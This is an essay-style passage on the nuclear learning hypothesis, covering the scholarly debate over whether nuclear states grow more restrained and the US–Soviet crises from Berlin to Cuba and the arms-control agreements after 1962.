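# The nuclear learning hypothesis and the early years of new nuclear states

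## The claim and the states it covers

The nuclear learning hypothesis is the claim that nuclear-armed states become more restrained over time because they learn from experience. If the hypothesis is right, a state is most dangerous in its first years with the bomb. The idea is part of a long argument in international relations over whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who led the optimistic side, wrote in 1981 that slow proliferation "gives states time to learn to live with" the weapons.

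Optimists in Waltz's tradition tend to think that the bomb makes leaders cautious automatically, because its destructive power is so obvious. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, objects that leaders have to learn what a nuclear weapon does and which moves might lead someone to use one. They may learn this late or badly. Whether the hypothesis holds matters for governments dealing with North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. If it holds, they need to get through some dangerous years, after which Pyongyang should become more cautious. If it fails, they have much less reason to expect the danger to pass.

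Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who think the hypothesis weak, reduce it to three claims in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022):

- The behaviour of a nuclear-armed state changes over time.
- The change is toward restraint.
- Learning causes the change.

Any of these claims can be false even if those above it are true. For example, a state might change by growing bolder, or it might grow calmer because the quarrel that drove it to build the bomb has ended. Advocates also disagree about how states learn. Michael Horowitz describes governments learning by trial and error where their arsenals help them. Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, studied officials throughout the U.S. and Soviet governments and found more learning in some areas of policy than in others. Michael Cohen emphasizes leaders' psychological reactions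 to a nuclear crisis.

### What restraint would look like

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. Conventional threats often fail because an attacker can hope to move first and win quickly. Gerchicoff points out that nuclear weapons remove much of the uncertainty about how a war would go, so leaders can see beforehand what it would do to them.

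The threat of retaliation works only if the weapons survive an attack. A second-strike force can absorb an attack and still retaliate, for instance from submarines or mobile launchers. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1958 that having the bomb does not automatically give a state such a force. Narang and Sagan recall that he also saw a drawback in building one, since dispersing weapons and keeping them on alert makes a deliberate attack less tempting but somewhat raises the risk of an accidental war. A new nuclear state usually lacks a secure second-strike force. Its rivals may then consider a preventive attack to stop it from acquiring or enlarging an arsenal, and its own leaders may feel they must use their weapons early in a crisis or lose them.

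According to the stability–instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, a secure nuclear deterrent makes smaller conflicts safer to start, and so more frequent. Two states could become very careful to avoid nuclear war but raid each other's borders more often than before.

According to Bell and Miller, advocates of the hypothesis expect an experienced nuclear state to reserve its weapons for deterrence, guard against accidents and miscalculation, plan for retaliation, and accept mutual vulnerability instead of racing to escape it. A government could do well on one of these and badly on another, so restraint has no single measure. Statistical studies mostly count militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of military force between states, so they would include a border raid but not a warhead that lacks a lock.

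### What counts as learning

Scholars use the word "learning" in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Tetlock, a psychologist, distinguished five usages in research on American and Soviet policy. Many writers on nuclear weapons start from Jack Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), which defines learning as a change in beliefs, skills or procedures that results from observing and interpreting experience. By this definition, a government can learn by watching another country's crisis, but it has not learned if it acts differently only because its circumstances have changed.

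Knopf separates factual learning from inferential learning. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey did factual learning when it measured the effects of the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the war. Deciding what those measurements meant for policy was inferential learning, and people with the same facts disagreed. Some wanted to abolish the weapons, some wanted forces that would give nobody a reason to strike first, and others saw an advantage in superiority. Only some of these inferences lead toward the stability Waltz expected. Knopf adds that rivals need to share them; a cautious government may not be much safer if its rival is bold.

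A second distinction is between value-neutral and normative senses of "learning". The value-neutral sense covers any change of belief that comes from experience, while the normative sense covers only lessons that are correct or useful. After an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev concluded that President Kennedy would respond weakly in later crises too. Naeem Salik (2015), citing Nye in *Nuclear Learning in Pakistan since 1998*, describes this as a wrong lesson with dangerous results. Khrushchev therefore learned only in the value-neutral sense. Levy favours that sense, partly because incorrect lessons also change policy. Knopf (2012), in an article on the concept in the *Nonproliferation Review*, says the choice depends on the analyst's purpose. Testing the hypothesis requires the neutral sense, because if only stabilizing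 lessons count as learning, then learning leads to stability by definition and no evidence could show otherwise.

Organizations do not literally learn as people do, a point Bell and Miller take from Levy. Individuals learn, and an institution keeps what they learn if somebody turns it into a routine. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, say this usually happens through standard operating procedures. Lessons can be lost before then; Lloyd Etheredge, whom Levy cites, thought the American government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the country's arsenal, has tried to retain its staff's knowledge by not rotating them the way the military rotates staff in other postings. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon,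 in *Nuclear Learning*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk, describes this arrangement and notes that Salik, who had served in the division, worried that it encourages groupthink.

The last distinction is between simple learning, in which a state changes its means but keeps its goals, and complex learning, in which it revises the goals or the beliefs behind them. Organization theorists draw a similar distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons for battlefield use illustrate the difference. Khan and Jacobs observe that these weapons might count as correct simple learning, since they address a tactical problem, and yet be a mistake for strategic stability, because they can prolong and intensify the rivalry with India. Complex learning would have meant asking whether Pakistan's growing nuclear requirements still served its security. Krepon reports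 Salik's later judgement that Pakistan had not yet asked this. A state can become more careful through simple learning alone, but it can presumably reverse the change if it has changed only its methods.

Some writers go further than the basic hypothesis and hold that only a crisis teaches caution. Dan Reiter's *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) supports this from outside the nuclear field. It proposed that governments tend to draw lessons only from high-impact events such as large wars and depressions, and tested the theory on the alliance choices of small powers in the twentieth century. Salik similarly argues from history that nuclear states rarely change course through deliberate study and usually need crises, conflicts, and trial and error.

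A further claim is that every new nuclear state must go through a crisis of its own. Even if crises teach powerfully, one frightening episode might be enough for everybody if later entrants could learn from others. Krepon notes that new entrants have a public record to study and existing models to follow, reject or adapt, but he also thinks that every nuclear state learns by doing. Research on business firms also supports both possibilities. Salik borrows a model in which companies entering foreign markets learn mostly through small steps of their own, but companies can also imitate respected firms, hire people who have the knowledge, or buy a company that has it.

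### Which states, and from when

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its weapons, and Narang and Sagan counted nine nuclear-armed states as of 2022. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory for some years after the Soviet collapse, but Moscow kept operational control, and scholars do not usually count these three among the nuclear states.

| State | Date of acquisition | Reason for dispute |
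|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | |
| Britain | 1952 | |
| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
| Israel | About 1967 (disputed) | Israel has never declared its weapons or openly tested one |
| South Africa | 1979 to 1982 (disputed) | It built its bombs in secret, without a full test, and gave them up by 1991 |
| India | 1974, late 1980s or 1998 (disputed) | It tested a device in 1974, first assembled weapons in the late 1980s and tested again in 1998 |
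| Pakistan | Late 1980s or 1998 (disputed) | It could probably assemble a weapon about a decade before its 1998 tests |
| North Korea | 2006 (disputed) | Its first test was weak, and estimates of when it had a usable weapon run from the 1990s to well after 2006 |

Even the undisputed dates are an imprecise guide to when a state acquired a nuclear force, because they mark only its first test. John Walker, writing on Britain in the *Nonproliferation Review*, shows that a credible capability also required reliable weapons, enough fissile material and the means of delivery, and that British officials were still working on these problems through the late 1960s. Most quantitative studies nonetheless class states as either nuclear or non-nuclear, a simplification that *Threats, Institutions, and Nuclear Learning*, a study of India, criticizes.

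Whether a case supports the hypothesis can depend on the date from which a state is counted as nuclear. Suppose a state counts as new for roughly its first ten years with usable weapons. If India is counted from 1998, the Kargil war with Pakistan in 1999 and the military standoff of 2001–02 both fall in its dangerous early phase, as the hypothesis predicts. If India is counted from the late 1980s, Kargil comes at about the end of that phase and the standoff comes after it, when India should already have been growing more careful. If India is counted from 1974, both crises come about a quarter of a century after it became a nuclear state.

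### Other reasons for a growing calm

If a state becomes calmer over its first decades with nuclear weapons, the best evidence that learning was the cause would be records showing that an official changed a belief because of an event they lived through or studied, and then acted on the new belief. Such records are rare, since governments keep most nuclear decisions secret. Without them, several other explanations fit a falling number of crises just as well.

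Crises may also become less frequent because the rivals have settled their dispute. Bell and Miller think this explains the drop in crises between Washington and Moscow after the early 1960s at least as well as learning does, and they point out that tension rose again in the 1980s as the political agreement between the two weakened. States also tend to seek the bomb when they feel most threatened, so the following years may look calmer simply because the starting point was so bad. One way to separate the explanations is to look at unsettled disputes. A state that has learned should handle even these with more care, and should do so with all of its adversaries. Calm that results from a settlement should be confined to one dyad, or pair of states, and should end when the settlement breaks down.

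Arsenals also grow and become harder to destroy as a state gets older. Leaders who no longer fear losing their weapons to a first strike have less reason to rush, whatever they believe. Timing can help distinguish this effect from learning. Learning is the better explanation if caution appears soon after a crisis, before the forces have changed, but not if it arrives with the first missile submarines. It is unclear, though, whether a bigger arsenal has a calming effect. Krepon warns that larger stockpiles lead to plans to attack military targets, that such plans raise fears of surprise attack, and that the resulting higher readiness makes accidents more likely. The effect of safety devices is also hard to separate from learning, because a lock on a warhead prevents accidents without any change in a leader's beliefs, but the decision to install it may itself have come from learning.

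A state's record may also improve because a cautious president replaces a reckless one, even if neither has changed their mind. Krepon found that few of the people he wrote about in a book on nuclear arms ever changed their views, though Paul Nitze was one exception, so turnover is a serious possibility. Researchers can test it by comparing the same leader before and after a crisis. If the institution itself has become cautious, that caution should also outlast the people who first acquired it.

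Luck is the hardest of these to rule out, because ten states make a very small sample. Narang and Sagan believe that the newer nuclear powers have so far avoided escalation largely through luck. A run of good outcomes cannot prove them wrong, so near misses are the useful evidence. If states learn, false alarms and lapses of control should become rarer as an arsenal ages, and procedures adopted after earlier scares should be what stops the ones that still occur. Near misses should continue at much the same rate if luck is the better explanation, and escaping them should depend on chance, such as who happened to be on duty.

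## The first two nuclear states and their crises, 1945–1962

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its officials could draw on only one case of their use. Scholars still argue about whether the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 caused Japan's surrender. Japan surrendered within days, which suggested that the bomb could make an enemy give in, but the Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan that same week. In their chapter for Narang and Sagan, Bell and Miller cite this dispute to show how hard it is to draw firm lessons about what nuclear weapons achieve politically.

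### The American monopoly and Korea

Berlin lay inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French forces held the western half of the city. In June 1948 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, cut the land routes to the western half. According to PBS's *Berlin Blockade*, Moscow was reacting to a new currency in the western zones and to the prospect of a strong German state, which worried it after two German invasions. The Western allies supplied the city by air. The United States also sent three groups of B-29 bombers to Europe, which put major Soviet targets within range.

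Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs American bombers and missiles today, calls these aircraft "a powerful weight" in the West's favour. It is hard to say how much they mattered. None had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, and Stalin kept up the blockade until May 1949, though he never tried to shoot down the airlift's planes. The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but it may have helped to keep the crisis from becoming a war.

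The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, according to a chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Having the bomb may have made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion, but he kept Soviet ground troops out of the fighting and sent pilots in secretly.

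American leaders hinted at nuclear use in Korea more than once. After China joined the war, Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the bomb was under active consideration, and the alarmed British prime minister flew to Washington. In the spring of 1951 Truman released nine bombs to the Air Force and sent bombers to the Pacific. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, left the war believing that nuclear threats worked, and later credited them with bringing about the armistice of July 1953. But Stalin had died that March and the new Soviet leaders wanted the war over, so the threats may have had little to do with the armistice.

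Some American officers had by then come to see the bomb as the normal way to fight. In October 1956 General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, received instructions to fit some of its long-range bombers for conventional bombing in the Middle East. He complained of having to "revert to archaic conventional techniques" (Maloney 2026, *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*), but his superior told him to do it anyway.

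### Khrushchev's missile threats

The Soviet Union first threatened other states with missiles during the Middle Eastern crisis behind that exchange. Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Britain, France and Israel attacked it at the end of October. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. He asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket techniques", and said that Moscow was ready to use force to restore peace. The text appears in Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956).

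Britain agreed to a ceasefire the next day. Most of the pressure on Britain came from the United States, which opposed the invasion and refused to support the falling pound. But the timing allowed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to think his missile threat had caused the ceasefire. Maloney notes that the usual account treats the threat as a bluff that succeeded and so set a dangerous precedent for 1962. No Soviet missile then in service could reach Britain from Soviet territory, so the rocket threat was certainly a bluff.

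Maloney thinks the usual account leaves out too much. He argues from newly declassified material that the nuclear forces of both sides helped to resolve the crisis. In August 1956 the Soviet Union had moved 60 medium bombers of nuclear-capable types to bases in Eastern Europe, from which they could threaten American bomber bases in Britain. At the height of the crisis 72 American B-47 bombers, at least half of them carrying nuclear weapons, flew a large operation in the Arctic. If Maloney is right, the Soviet threat was backed by more military force than Western governments assumed. It is still doubtful that the threat changed British policy. Khrushchev had boasted of his rockets to Eden in person that April, and Maloney finds no sign that this deterred Eden.

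Khrushchev tried pressure again over Berlin. In November 1958 he threatened to give East Germany control of the Western powers' access routes unless they left the city within six months. He let the deadline pass, then set a new one when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. East Germany was losing its young and educated people through Berlin. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of six decades of historical writing, puts the total who left from 1945 to 1961 at between 2.8 and 4 million.

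Western troops could not have held Berlin with conventional weapons, and NATO's plans for defending it relied on nuclear ones. Kennedy declared that an attack on West Berlin would be an attack on the whole alliance, and he obtained authority to mobilize reserves. In August Khrushchev let the East Germans build a wall, which stopped the refugees but left the Western garrisons in place. In October he dropped his deadline, and the Western powers remained in the city after three years of threats.

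Khrushchev had also lost his best bluff, that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. Many Americans had come to believe this after it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. By 1961 reconnaissance satellites had shown that the United States was far ahead, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced this in October. Early the next year Khrushchev compared the policy he wanted to a glass filled until the water stands slightly above the rim. He meant to press as hard as he could without causing a war.

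### Missiles for Cuba

In May 1962, while visiting Bulgaria, Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had tried to overthrow Fidel Castro's revolutionary government there at the Bay of Pigs. Morgan identifies Khrushchev's two main motives as protecting Cuba and narrowing the American lead in missiles. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from home, but it had more than 500 shorter-range ones that could do so from Cuba. Khrushchev also needed a success and resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Few historians still think he wanted something to trade for Berlin, partly because he never raised Berlin during the crisis.

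Khrushchev's foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States. Anastas Mikoyan was the only member of the ruling Presidium who openly objected. Several aides and Cuban officials later urged Khrushchev to announce a conventional arms package and a defence treaty, which might have protected Cuba at much less risk, but he chose to send the missiles in secret. The plan included 36 medium-range missiles, 24 intermediate-range missiles that never arrived, and about 43,000 troops. The Soviet Union also shipped 164 nuclear warheads, 104 of them for short-range weapons meant to repel an invasion.

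Soviet military papers that Russia declassified in 2022 make the deployment to Cuba look careless as well as bold. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who used the papers, call it "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble". The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes how troops arrived unprepared for the tropical climate, which corroded their equipment and blew its fuses.

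Kennedy warned publicly on 4 September that offensive weapons in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. Khrushchev responded by secretly sending more nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. The warning came too late to stop an operation already under way, and by prompting the shipment it made an invasion more dangerous for American troops.

American intelligence also made the mistake of overlooking something it had already learned. In 1959 the Soviet Union secretly kept medium-range missiles in East Germany for about six months, apparently to bring Britain within range. The CIA reported this in January 1961, but in September 1962 its analysts wrote that the Soviet Union had never placed such missiles abroad. Nobody mentioned the East German deployment in Kennedy's meetings the following month.

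### Discovery and quarantine

The first missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. The next day officials in Washington, who did not know this, suspended flights by U-2 high-altitude spy planes directly over central Cuba because they feared losing one. The pause lasted five weeks. A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later.

Kennedy at first leaned toward an air strike. He and his advisers, who met as the Executive Committee, gradually came to favor a naval blockade, which would kill fewer people and leave time for diplomacy. On 21 October the general in charge of tactical aircraft told him that even a large strike would miss some of the missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade on television the next evening, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war under international law.

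American nuclear forces went on alert. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Strategic Air Command spread its nuclear-armed B-47s over about forty airfields and kept many B-52s in the air. The blockade could stop new weapons from arriving but could not remove those already in Cuba. Kennedy planned to bomb and perhaps invade if work on the sites continued.

### 27 October

By Saturday 27 October Kennedy had two letters from Khrushchev. In the first, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, he also asked the United States to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Between the two letters he had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposing such a trade. Historians now agree that Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years many writers thought that tougher colleagues had imposed the second on him.

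While the Executive Committee discussed its reply, a Soviet missile battery in eastern Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on these planes. The officers in Cuba expected an invasion and feared that Anderson's photographs would guide it. They could not reach the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, so one of his deputies gave permission to fire.

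Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, treated this breach of orders lightly. In *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, Malinovsky (1962) told Khrushchev that the plane had spent an hour and 21 minutes over Cuba and that two missiles had brought it down to keep the photographs from the Americans. In a cable the same day, 28 October, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev only that he had been "too hasty". Nobody was punished. In Washington the shootdown looked like a deliberate escalation, and no one could explain why Khrushchev would order it while offering a deal. Kennedy had said earlier that he would attack the responsible battery if this happened, but he now decided to wait.

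Another U-2 had flown into Soviet airspace by mistake. Captain Charles Maultsby was on a routine flight to sample the air near the North Pole when he lost his way and flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in Siberia, where Soviet fighters chased him. He was running out of fuel and, according to HistoryNet, shut down his engine and glided. The National Security Archive (2008) published his exact route from a map that the journalist Michael Dobbs had found.

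Two American fighters took off from Alaska to protect Maultsby, carrying nuclear-tipped missiles because of the alert. Blanton stresses in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that this was standard procedure and that the highest officials mostly did not know about such dangers. Maultsby got home safely. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

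That evening American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, to the surface. The Navy had been dropping small explosive charges to signal it to come up, but the crew apparently had not been told about this procedure. The air inside was foul and the temperature had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed onto the conning tower, he met searchlights and gunfire from a low-flying aircraft.

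Historians disagree about what followed. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, who stood beside Savitsky. Arkhipov said in 1997 that a captain in this position could have dived and assumed that war had begun, but he did not say that Savitsky tried to. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said in 2012 that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. According to Ketov, a signals officer was blocking the ladder, and during the delay Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky that the Americans were only signalling. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, had earlier described an order, given while the submarine was still underwater, to prepare the torpedo.

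Neither Ketov nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was angry about the publicity and had reason to protect his service. The commanders also left the incident out of their draft report in December 1962. Morgan accepts the version in which the ladder was blocked and concludes that B-59 was somewhat less close to firing than earlier writers thought. The order to fire never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Even so, the outcome seems to have depended partly on who was standing next to the captain, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the incident.

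### The bargain and the invasion that did not happen

Kennedy's formal reply on Saturday evening offered only a promise not to invade. He then told a few advisers that he would also remove the Jupiters within four or five months if Moscow kept this secret. His brother Robert took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports Robert Kennedy as saying that the military wanted permission to return fire after the loss of the U-2. The Americans asked for an answer within a day.

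Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, alarmed by the unauthorized shootdown and by news that Castro wanted a Soviet nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy had privately put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Kennedy meant to attack within days if the bargain failed. His advisers did not know about the 104 warheads for short-range weapons, which American officials learned of only in 1992. Morgan thinks that Soviet troops would probably have used some of them. Three cruise missiles stood ready near the American base at Guantánamo, and a lieutenant with a few technicians could have launched one. Radchenko and Zubok are less sure. In a passage that the online journal Current (2023) reprinted, they say that Soviet troops in Cuba had no advance authority to launch missiles at the United States, and they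 doubt that the troops had it for the shorter-range weapons either. But a lack of authority might not have stopped the troops during an invasion, since the officers who shot down Anderson had also acted without it.

### Whether these were early years

By the usual count, the worst crisis of the period came too late for the hypothesis.

| Crisis | Years after first American weapon (1945) | Years after first Soviet test (1949) | Years after first Soviet intercontinental missile test (1957) |
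|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | 3 | – | – |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | 5–8 | 1–4 | – |
| Suez, 1956 | 11 | 7 | – |
| Berlin ultimatum, 1958 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Berlin ultimatum renewed, 1961 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Cuba, 1962 | 17 | 13 | 5 |

If a nuclear state counts as new for roughly its first ten years, neither country was new in 1962. Soviet policy had also grown bolder. Stalin was fairly careful in the first years after his 1949 test, and Khrushchev took the greatest risk in 1962, 13 years after it.

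The Soviet record fits the learning hypothesis better if the count of years starts when Moscow could first strike the United States. Until then, Soviet leaders had little experience of a confrontation in which both homelands were at risk. Both Berlin ultimatums and the Cuban crisis came within about five years of the first Soviet intercontinental missile test, in 1957. The exact starting date is uncertain, because in 1956 American signals intelligence had already detected Soviet bombers refuelling in flight and covering intercontinental distances. But the Cuban crisis falls in the first decade whether the count starts in 1956 or 1957.

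Researchers might choose this clock because it fits the hypothesis, so anyone who uses it should apply it to other rivalries as well. For North Korea and the United States, it would start around 2017, when Pyongyang first tested intercontinental missiles, instead of 2006. The clock also doesn't explain American behavior. The United States could bomb the Soviet Union from the late 1940s, so it was an experienced nuclear state by 1962 on either count, but it still sent missiles to Turkey and came close to invading Cuba.

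Morgan sees Khrushchev's gamble as the act of a leader who felt weak and feared losing more ground, which suggests that the small Soviet arsenal mattered as much as any inexperience. What Khrushchev had learned by 1962 also seems to have made him less careful. He probably concluded from Suez that missile threats worked, and from the Bay of Pigs that Kennedy was weak.

The clearest signs of caution appeared during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy did not retaliate when an American plane was shot down, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles a day later. Neither side's forces had changed in the meantime, so a larger or safer arsenal cannot explain their caution. Fear can explain it, and Michael Cohen later based his theory of nuclear learning partly on Khrushchev's reaction. But a leader may back away from immediate danger without becoming more cautious in the next crisis, so only the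 two governments' conduct after October 1962 could show whether the caution would last.

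## What Washington and Moscow changed after the Cuban missile crisis, 1963–1991

Kennedy and Khrushchev had little time to act on whatever they had learned in October 1962. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power eleven months later. If the United States and the Soviet Union did become more careful, that caution had to continue under leaders who had felt the danger less directly.

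Kennedy and Khrushchev did make a start. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, traces the talks on a nuclear test ban to a speech that Kennedy gave at American University shortly after the crisis. Their successors continued the work, and by 1972 the two governments had reached these main agreements:

| Year | Agreement | Problem | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Messages between the leaders took hours in a crisis | A direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow |
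| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Fallout, and the spread of the bomb to new states | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | More states seemed likely to build the bomb | Nuclear members will not help others to get the bomb; the other members will not acquire it |
| 1971 | Accidents agreement | An accident or a false warning could look like an attack | Each side warns the other of unexplained nuclear incidents and of some missile tests |
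| 1972 | Incidents at Sea agreement | Ships and aircraft of the two navies harassed each other | No mock attacks; ships signal when they exercise with submarines |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences could make a first strike more tempting | Two small defended sites for each country |
| 1972 | Interim agreement on offensive arms | Both sides kept adding missiles | A five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers |

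### What the agreements dealt with

Some of these measures match particular dangers of 1962. A faster link might have let Khrushchev tell Kennedy that he had not ordered the attack on Major Anderson's U-2, but only once he had learned what happened himself. The sea agreement forbids crews to shine searchlights on the bridge of a passing ship, and the captain of B-59 faced something similar when he surfaced. But that agreement came ten years after Cuba, and the navies had a more recent reason for it, because an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan in May 1967.

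The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt largely with other countries. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Nye called the test ban the first significant arms control agreement and said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both justified it partly as a way to slow proliferation. The ban allowed underground testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union continued.

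China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and West Germany and Japan looked capable of following. According to Doğan, in *Explaining the Long Peace*, this gave Washington and Moscow a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States also shelved its plan for a Multilateral Force, under which NATO allies would have shared control of nuclear weapons. The resulting Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty placed substantial obligations on states without the bomb, while the two superpowers gave up little beyond agreeing in principle to begin talks on their own arsenals.

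Those talks produced the arms limits of 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, on the reasoning that a country with good defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. Each government thereby left its own population exposed to retaliation. This looks like complex learning, because for most of history governments had assumed that more defence meant more safety. The freeze on launchers was much weaker because it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to fit several.

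### Nye's patchwork of rules

In a 1987 article on nuclear learning, Nye tried to explain why two hostile states had accepted any such limits. He used the idea of a regime, which political scientists had developed mainly for trade and finance. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that leads states to expect certain behaviour from one another. Its members can dislike each other, but they need a way to tell whether the others are cheating.

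The political scientist Robert Jervis had doubted that the idea of a security regime fitted the superpowers. As Doğan summarizes him, such a regime can form only if the great powers want one and believe that the others value it too. None can believe that expansion is the best way to become secure, and all must see war and the pursuit of security alone as harmful to themselves. Jervis thought that narrow, short-term self-interest could explain most of the restraint between Washington and Moscow. The precedents were ambiguous, and either government could abandon them when its interests changed.

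Nye conceded that no regime governed the whole relationship and proposed treating it as "a patchwork quilt or a mosaic of subissues", some of which had real rules. He also argued that learning and regimes strengthen each other, which would allow a lesson to survive a change of leader. Officials who have changed their minds about a danger may agree on a rule, and the rule then creates regular contacts through which their successors keep learning. Under the sea agreement, for example, naval officers from both sides met every year to review recent incidents.

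Nye examined five areas of the nuclear relationship.

Both governments learned early and separately how destructive nuclear weapons were, mostly from weapons tests and calculations. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader and heard the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. He then decided that nobody could ever use them, and could sleep again. He later made threats over Suez and Berlin, so a leader can understand what the bomb does and still think it safe to make threats with it. The lesson also spread unevenly. In a 1965 Soviet dispute cited by Nye, General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion that nuclear war could still serve politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that nobody could win a nuclear war until 1985.

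False alarms and accidents convinced both governments that they could lose control of events. This concern led to the hotline, agreements on nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, and new locks on nuclear weapons.

**Proliferation.** Washington and Moscow had shared nuclear technology in the 1950s and gradually realized that their exports would not stay in peaceful use. They began to cooperate on preventing proliferation in the mid-1960s, well before they limited their own arms. The change came too late in some cases, including that of India, whose 1974 test used material that American exports under the Atoms for Peace programme had helped to supply.

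**Arms race stability.** Each side came to see the arms race as volatile and expensive. According to Nye, more than two decades passed before the two sides' separate changes of mind in these first four areas led to formal cooperation.

**Deterrent force structure** concerns which weapons and basing arrangements make a first strike less tempting. The evidence of shared learning is thinnest here. In one of Nye's examples, the U.S. Air Force decided that keeping train-carried missiles in garrisons might be safe enough after seeing the Soviet Union do so with its new SS-24. The Air Force did learn from the other side, but only about a technique. When Nye listed the areas of converging belief again in 2011, he included only the other four.

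Nye calls learning by large organizations "lumpy and discontinuous". He thinks that Washington and Moscow learned a great deal from the Berlin and Cuban crises, but that they also learned in other ways. Two rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades may discover that cooperation benefits them both. Ideas also spread between the two countries through informal meetings of scientists, such as the Pugwash conferences. Nye accepted that some lessons could be bad, writing that "negative, as well as positive, learning can occur", a line that Bell and Miller quote against the hypothesis.

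Scholars also disagree about which side learned from the crisis. Steven Weber, as Doğan reports, thought it changed beliefs in Washington far more than in Moscow. American officials saw that their large lead in nuclear weapons had given them little usable power, while Soviet planners still believed that the stronger side would win a war. By contrast, *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, treats the crisis as the formative event that led Khrushchev to rethink his beliefs. Both could be right if Khrushchev's successors, who rapidly built up the Soviet missile force, did not share his new beliefs.

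### Alerts and war plans

Bell and Miller test Nye's account by asking whether the superpowers learned the kinds of restraint that advocates of the hypothesis expect. They leave out proliferation because judging another country's plans is a different task from managing one's own arsenal, and probably easier to learn. This excludes some of Nye's better evidence, but the choice seems fair in a test of whether states handle their own weapons with more restraint.

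In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on higher alert. He wanted Moscow to fear that he might do something drastic in Vietnam, so that it would press North Vietnam for concessions, but the alert produced none. Nixon had been Eisenhower's vice president and believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. He was apparently still relying on that older and more doubtful lesson seven years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had been a nuclear power for 24 years.

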